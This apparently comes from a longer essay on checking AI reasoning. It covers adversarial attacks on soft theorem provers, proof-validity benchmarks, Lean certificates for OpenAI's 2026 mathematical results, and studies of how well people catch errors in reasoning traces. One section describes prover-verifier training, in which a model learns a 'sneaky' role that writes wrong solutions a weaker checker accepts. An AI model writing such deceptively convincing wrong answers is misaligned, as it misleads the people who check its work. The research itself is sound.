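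Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, trained a second network to find changes to RuleTaker puzzles that would fool the first. It could negate the question, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule that had the fact as its conclusion. After each change, a solver worked out the new correct answer. In one successful attack, only one rule had "Dave is big" as its conclusion:

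> If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big.

Another rule was that nice, furry people are big, but nothing left in the puzzle established that Dave was nice, that Fiona was round or that Charlie was furry. The network still answered that Dave was big.

These attacks fooled the strongest network 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for the best existing method. Two existing methods, which replace words with synonyms, seemed to succeed in 81 and 84 percent of cases, but these rates fell to 22 and 10 percent once the solver recomputed the right answers. In most of the apparent successes, the substitutions had changed the right answer, and the network had changed its answer accordingly.

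The solver's verdict is debatable when synonyms are involved. It treats "Mark is smart" and "Mark is intelligent" as unrelated, so a network that draws the same conclusion from both is counted as fooled, although most readers would do the same. Gaskell and colleagues' own attacks avoid this problem because they don't use synonyms.

### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

The networks in those experiments were small and specialised. For general models, the most detailed evidence comes from ProofGrid, the set of formal-proof tests by Arkoudas and Batzoglou. Its 15 tasks include writing proofs, finding errors in them, restoring hidden parts and filling gaps. Most use NDL, a language for natural deduction, the style of proof in which one may assume something temporarily and see what follows. NDL is small enough to explain in a short prompt. The problems contain only abstract symbols,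 so a model's knowledge of the world doesn't help.

Models that score similarly when graded only on their answers score differently when graded on their proofs. The table's first column gives their scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the second gives their scores on writing simple ProofGrid proofs.

| Model | Correct answers, MATH-500 | Valid proofs, ProofGrid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
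| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 percent and o4-mini 6 percent, though o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5 percent on a 2025 mathematics contest. None of the 24 models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested solved the hardest tasks. All the models named here date from 2025, and models that now prove research theorems would presumably do much better.

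The proof checker ignores small slips of notation and reports the first real error of logic. Its reports showed that the best models often had a sound plan for a proof but carried it out badly, so the low scores don't rule out some grasp of why the conclusion followed.

Models also often wrote proof steps that they rejected when shown those steps alone. For example, a model might infer "A" from "if A then B" and "B" in the middle of a long proof, yet correctly answer that "A" doesn't follow when asked about that step separately. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and measure it with an index that compares a model's proofs with its separate judgments. They find high instability even in top models that do well on a task. The all-at-once version of ProofWriter had the same weakness in 2020.

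A solver can't behave this way, because a rule that permits a step in one proof permits it in every other. If a network can recognise a bad step in isolation, it doesn't make all the same errors when checking as when writing, so showing it each step separately should catch some of its mistakes. Its stated confidence is a poor substitute for this check. On a task that involved filling gaps in chains of equations, many models were much more confident than their accuracy justified.

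### An English proof, then a formal one

Mathematics now provides the best evidence that a reasoner can work in English without losing certainty. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they do so only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and finished a version in Lean the next day. The company has published both versions. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still need to turn into understanding.

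OpenAI had followed the same order with ten earlier results. According to a description quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then formalised each one. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that its staff helped with the formalisation.

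This works only because translation into formal language has become much better and faster. The formal versions of 26 textbooks that Meta released in May 2026 were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. In September, Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, the company could do it in 30 hours.

Supporters of English can say these results suggest that people can find an argument in one medium and certify it in another. Defenders of logic can reply that the certainty still comes from the formal version. Both are right, and the practical question is how much the formal version covers.

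A Lean certificate covers only the theorem stated in the Lean file. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. One exception refutes the conjecture, and Lean checked one. The accompanying manuscripts also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the certificate does not cover this broader claim.

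The Lean file itself also needs checking, because Lean lets authors mark an unfinished proof with the word "sorry" or declare extra axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files for OpenAI's ten results contain neither. It adds that a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the conjecture in the title, because a mistake there gives a theorem that is "true and off target".

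That judgment can be quite easy in mathematics. One of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. Someone who knows the subject can check those nine lines and rely on Lean to check the proof.

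Four days after that release, 42 percent of the 372 problems had a complete Lean certificate, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, according to Leech and colleagues. They call such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI warned in its own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). A proof can remain unformalized for years. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument needed corrections and grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal version settled the matter only in November 2026.

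A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't have to follow the English argument step by step. The model may repair a gap or take a different route. So the Lean proof doesn't show that every English step was valid, or that the English text describes how the model found the result. Even an expert can use a Lean proof to gain confidence in a result well before understanding the written argument. Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of one of the new theorems in 2016, presumed in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof was correct because a Lean version reportedly existed, but still expected to need time to digest it.

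### Why law and medicine are different

The nine-line statement about the zeta function depends on a definition that mathematicians share. A lawyer or a doctor could also write an argument in English and have a model formalise it, but no comparable library defines "reasonable care" or "clinically stable", and experts may disagree about whether a given formula captures either term.

The premises are also less certain. Mathematicians rarely dispute the axioms that Lean uses, whereas a court has to decide which witness to believe, and a test result may be wrong. If an argument has 20 premises, each 97 percent likely to be true, the formula at the start of this section guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 40 percent likely. The real figure may well be higher, but the solver can't show it.

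Many reasoning steps aren't deductive. Fever, a cough and shortness of breath make pneumonia more likely but don't entail it. Adding the premise that everyone with these symptoms has pneumonia would make the step valid, but that premise is false. A formula with a probability would be more accurate, though someone would have to supply the number. In both cases the uncertainty moves from the step to the premises.

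Conclusions in these fields also depend on what people know at the time. A new allergy test can make yesterday's correct prescription wrong, whereas a theorem stays proved. Many mathematicians may examine the statement of one famous theorem, but every patient and every legal case brings new facts that somebody has to translate into formal logic and check.

VeriCoT's results are consistent with this, since on ProofWriter's puzzles a pass was much stronger evidence of a correct answer than it was in biomedicine or tax law. Formal checks are still useful for the deductive parts of these fields, such as calculating a tax bill or comparing a dose with a fixed maximum.

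### A sound logic that takes its facts from a network

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) use formal logic to reason and a language model to supply the truth values of atomic sentences. Atomic sentences, such as Sedative(valium), contain no "and", "not", "if" or "every".

The system puts two separate requests to the model about each atomic sentence, one to verify it and one to refute it, and combines the replies:

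| Model verifies it | Model refutes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Conflict |
| No | No | Gap |

The program stores the result permanently so that a sentence can't be true at one point in a proof and false at another. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about Valium doesn't affect conclusions about unrelated drugs.

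The reasoning provably remains sound and complete, meaning that the system's rules can derive a conclusion from some premises exactly when the conclusion follows from those premises under every assignment of values that a language model could supply. The proof is short. The logic already allows any values the model gives, and the program's store could hold any values the logic allows. The theorem assumes that the stored values don't change and that the English wording put to the model matches the formula.

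So the theorem is relative to the model's replies and would hold just as well if a coin decided them. Allen and colleagues are explicit that it concerns how the logic handles the values and not whether they are right. They measured accuracy separately, on true and false answers to science and general-knowledge questions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance on the true answers and the false ones. These are the results for the three stronger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick:

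| Questions | One request: score | Two requests: score | Two requests: share with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 59% |
| General knowledge (SimpleQA) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 58% |

The comparison is uneven because the models had to give a verdict on every case when given a single request, but could skip difficult cases when given a pair. The design allows this partly because a doctor may prefer no answer to a wrong one. Still, in about 30 percent of cases the models both verified and refuted the same answer, and the verdicts they did give were often wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

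The system may be more useful for finding false premises, which an ordinary solver does not check. Allen and colleagues built a rule base about medicines with 28 rules and 200 facts, and deliberately included false rules, such as one that all benzodiazepines are non-addictive. From these the program derived 712 further statements, including that Valium is non-addictive. It then asked GPT-4o about each one and found 92 conflicts between the rule base and the model's replies. It flagged the claims that Valium and all 25 opioids are non-addictive. The logical derivations took six milliseconds, while the whole run took almost 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent on requests to the model.

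The researchers had planted the errors in that example, and the errors concerned well-known drugs. A conflict shows only that the rule base and the model disagree, so a pharmacist still has to decide which is right. In the library example, the method could flag a strange general rule but not a fact about Rosa. Her enrollment status was not in any model's training data, so the correct result for that sentence is a gap. The library could give the model the college roll, but if the roll still listed Rosa after she had left, the model would probably confirm that she is enrolled.

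## Can people find the errors in what they read?

Inspectability is how well a person can see from the record what the system relied on and where it went wrong. It depends on the reader as well as the record. For example, a clerk who reads "Rosa is enrolled at the college" might catch that the entry is outdated if they know Rosa has left. The way to measure inspectability is to give people records with known errors and count how many they find.

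### Catching wrong answers or trusting them

An explanation may make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) says that Bansal and colleagues found this effect in 2021 with older kinds of AI. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with language models too, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when they were shown sources or when the explanation had visible inconsistencies.

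Palod and colleagues tested people who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The five groups of 25 differed in what they saw beside the answer.

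| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, but accepted wrong ones about as often. These results don't quite support the study's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. The results for one-sided arguments fit that conclusion better. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, but each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

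Even in the best group, people accepted almost half of the wrong answers. Readers who called a trace helpful accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and were right to accept or reject it 56 percent of the time. Readers who called a trace unhelpful were right 67 percent of the time, perhaps because confused reasoning often came with a wrong answer.

### Which errors readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and its caption was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in most of the texts. When the text contradicted itself, 69 percent of readers reported an error, and when it included an invented detail, 66 percent did. Only 39 percent reported one when a necessary premise or step was missing. When the text had no planted error, 15.5 percent still reported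 one.

The low figure for omissions may be partly because the question asked about "a factual or logical error", and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. But omissions were also the most common fault in explanations that six models wrote without planted errors. "Rosa is enrolled, so she pays no late fees" leaves out her membership, and a clerk may assume it without noticing that it has lapsed. VeriCoT's list of added premises could help with this kind of error.

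Confident wording, such as "without doubt", also made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors 40.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent when the wording was cautious. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people whose text contained no errors.

Layout also matters, though people may not prefer the layout that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual questions. The table shows how often they picked the step with the error, how often they reported an error in a correct solution, and which layout they liked best overall.

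| Format | Found the error | False alarms | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The plain chain of thought did best on both measures, while the plan was the most popular. But each person checked each format on only one problem, so a few readers can change the results a lot. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent match 2 readers in 26 and 5 in 24. Everyone also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could compare them. A clerk who reads one explanation of Rosa's fees has nothing to compare it with, so 95.5 percent is probably too high an estimate for ordinary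 use.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's writing clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic, rewarding it only for the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it wrote longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible.

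In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Excluding four contractors whose judgments were no better than chance left 15,983 judgments. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The time limit makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of obscure writing.

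The remedy was to train the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The sneaky solutions go into the training data for the next verifier, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

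In the most effective version, s is how far the verifier's rating exceeds the average for the same problem and role:

```
Helpful role:   correct answer  +s     wrong answer  −s
Sneaky role:    correct answer  −s     wrong answer  +s
Either role:    −1 if the rating is not above average
```

After this training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those of the original model, and the solutions were correct more often. However, the training gave up about half of the accuracy gained by rewarding answers alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In a pilot with 10 people, participants became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot's design may have affected this result.

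Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their tests, the solver got 57.0 percent of problems right and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time. Their version of the older method got 22.3 percent right, perhaps partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its solution. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

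As with VeriCoT, the text that passes may be a good argument for the answer without showing how the model reached it. Such an argument is enough to check one sum, but someone trying to find out why the solver keeps making the same mistake needs the original reasoning.

### The traces that help models most

A similar conflict appears when developers use one model's reasoning to train another. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on questions about the timing of events. The training examples came with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or short correct reasoning assembled by a program. Three of the four models performed best when trained on R1's own reasoning.

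One hundred people then rated the four kinds of text, 25 for each kind. R1's reasoning scored lowest, averaging about 3.4 out of 5 for how well people could follow and anticipate it, while the program's reasoning scored between 4.5 and 4.9. Readers also rated R1's reasoning far more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31. Yet the program's reasoning was among the least useful for training. The ratings measured how the texts felt to read, and nobody had to find an error. Lim and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat how a text feels to read as a measure of how well people can find its errors.

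Readers also have trouble telling which parts of a trace the model used. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed sentences one at a time from traces by two reasoning models and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. Eighty people then answered 50 questions by choosing which of four earlier sentences had affected a later one. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In one question, the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because removing it changed the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters".

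That example suggests the test is stricter than most readers need, because removing a filler phrase may change what the model writes next without changing the calculation or the answer. The experiment still shows that a sentence's apparent importance is a poor guide to its influence on the text that follows.

### Ten sentences and ten thousand words

A proof tree of 10 sentences and a reasoning trace of 10,000 words are both written in English, but at 250 words a minute, the tree takes less than a minute to read and the trace takes 40. Lim and colleagues' solutions averaged about four steps, so their results are weak evidence of how well people find errors in a trace of that length.

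As a text gets longer, the work of checking it can grow much faster than the time needed to read it. A reader looking for two sentences that contradict each other has 45 pairs to compare in a text of 10 sentences, and 179,700 if the 10,000 words make 600 sentences. A proof tree avoids most of this work because each conclusion is linked to its premises, so a reader can check it against two or three sentences. In a free trace, a sentence may depend on anything before it, and an error may be in an attempt that the model later abandoned.

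False alarms also become more likely as solutions get longer. If people wrongly report an error in 7.7 percent of correct four-step solutions, and every step carries the same independent risk, they would wrongly report an error in more than 85 percent of correct 100-step solutions.

Explanations that readers prefer may not help them judge answers more accurately. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an 80-person test of explanations in which each step was meant to make sense on its own. Readers found these more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought, but did not judge the answers more accurately. The paper suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit.

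A summary is quicker to read than the full trace, but it can omit the faulty step, just as the models' replies in Young's experiments often omitted the hint that their reasoning had mentioned. Making the trace easier to navigate may be a safer way to save time. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), interactive displays let people go to the relevant steps without reading everything. People checked reasoning more accurately with these displays than with plain text, and did best with a graph of the steps.

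### Making formal records readable

Formal records have the same problem with length, and most people can't read the notation either. But a program can check whether a shorter version has the same meaning as the original. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses this check in PolicySummarizer, a tool for the rules that decide who may open which files on a cloud service.

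These rules can be hard to read even when they are short. In one example, a musician's policy allows everyone to fetch every file, then denies access to everything except certain songs and lyrics. PolicySummarizer first works out exactly which files the policy allows and describes their names with a pattern. For this policy the pattern has more than 4,000 characters. A language model then shortens it:

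```
(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)
```

Here `.*` stands for any characters and `|` means "or". A program compares the two patterns:

> similarity = names that both patterns allow ÷ names that at least one allows

If the exact pattern allows 100 names, and the short one allows 95 of those and 5 others, the similarity is 95 ÷ 105, or about 0.90. When the similarity falls below a limit the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. The limit should be 1 for important policies, since a short pattern with a similarity of 0.99 could leave out the one confidential file that the policy exposes. The comparison also covers only names up to a fixed length.

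Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool with 41 graduate students and software engineers. Everyone answered questions from the raw policies, written in a data format called JSON, and then answered the same questions with the summaries.

| Task | Raw policy | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| List all the files a policy allows | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name an allowed file outside one folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
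| Say what access a change added | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| Say what access a change removed | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

On the hardest task, accuracy rose from 39 percent (16 correct answers) to 93 percent (38 correct answers). Some of the gain may have come from seeing the policies a second time. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that this practice could have corrected half of the earlier mistakes, which would have raised the number of correct answers to only 28.5.

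The comparison also favors the tool because PolicySummarizer computes the differences between policies itself, so people mainly had to read off the result. In the last two tasks, the two policies allowed exactly the same files, and the right answer was that nothing had changed. The study had no group with unchecked summaries, so it can't show how much the check contributed to people's accuracy.

Vatsa and colleagues provide separate evidence that the check is needed. They had language models explain policies in English and then rebuild the policies from those explanations. With one model, only 36 percent of the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals, even though its explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar. A reader comparing those explanations could easily have missed the difference.

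PolicySummarizer's summaries are still patterns, which suit engineers better than a desk clerk. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a system that aims to give auditors explanations in English. One network explains a formal certificate, another rebuilds the certificate from the explanation, and a program checks the rebuilt version for anything the original doesn't support. The system scored 90.0 percent on this test, compared with 76.1 percent for the best pair of general language models. But an explanation can pass while leaving things out, and omissions were the errors that Park and colleagues' readers most often missed.

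### A correct proof that its author can't explain

Lean can check a proof so that people don't have to search it for invalid steps, as it did for OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture. But it doesn't give anyone an understanding of why the theorem is true. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their results. Each paper submitted for 2027 must come with a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

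The video and the proof checker catch different failures. An author may explain the main idea well but overlook an invalid step on page 60, which Lean would reject. Another may submit a proof that Lean accepts but be unable to say which assumption matters or whether the method would work on a related problem. A video only partly tests this understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Unexpected questions would be harder to prepare for, but asking them of every author would take reviewers a lot of time, since the public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026.
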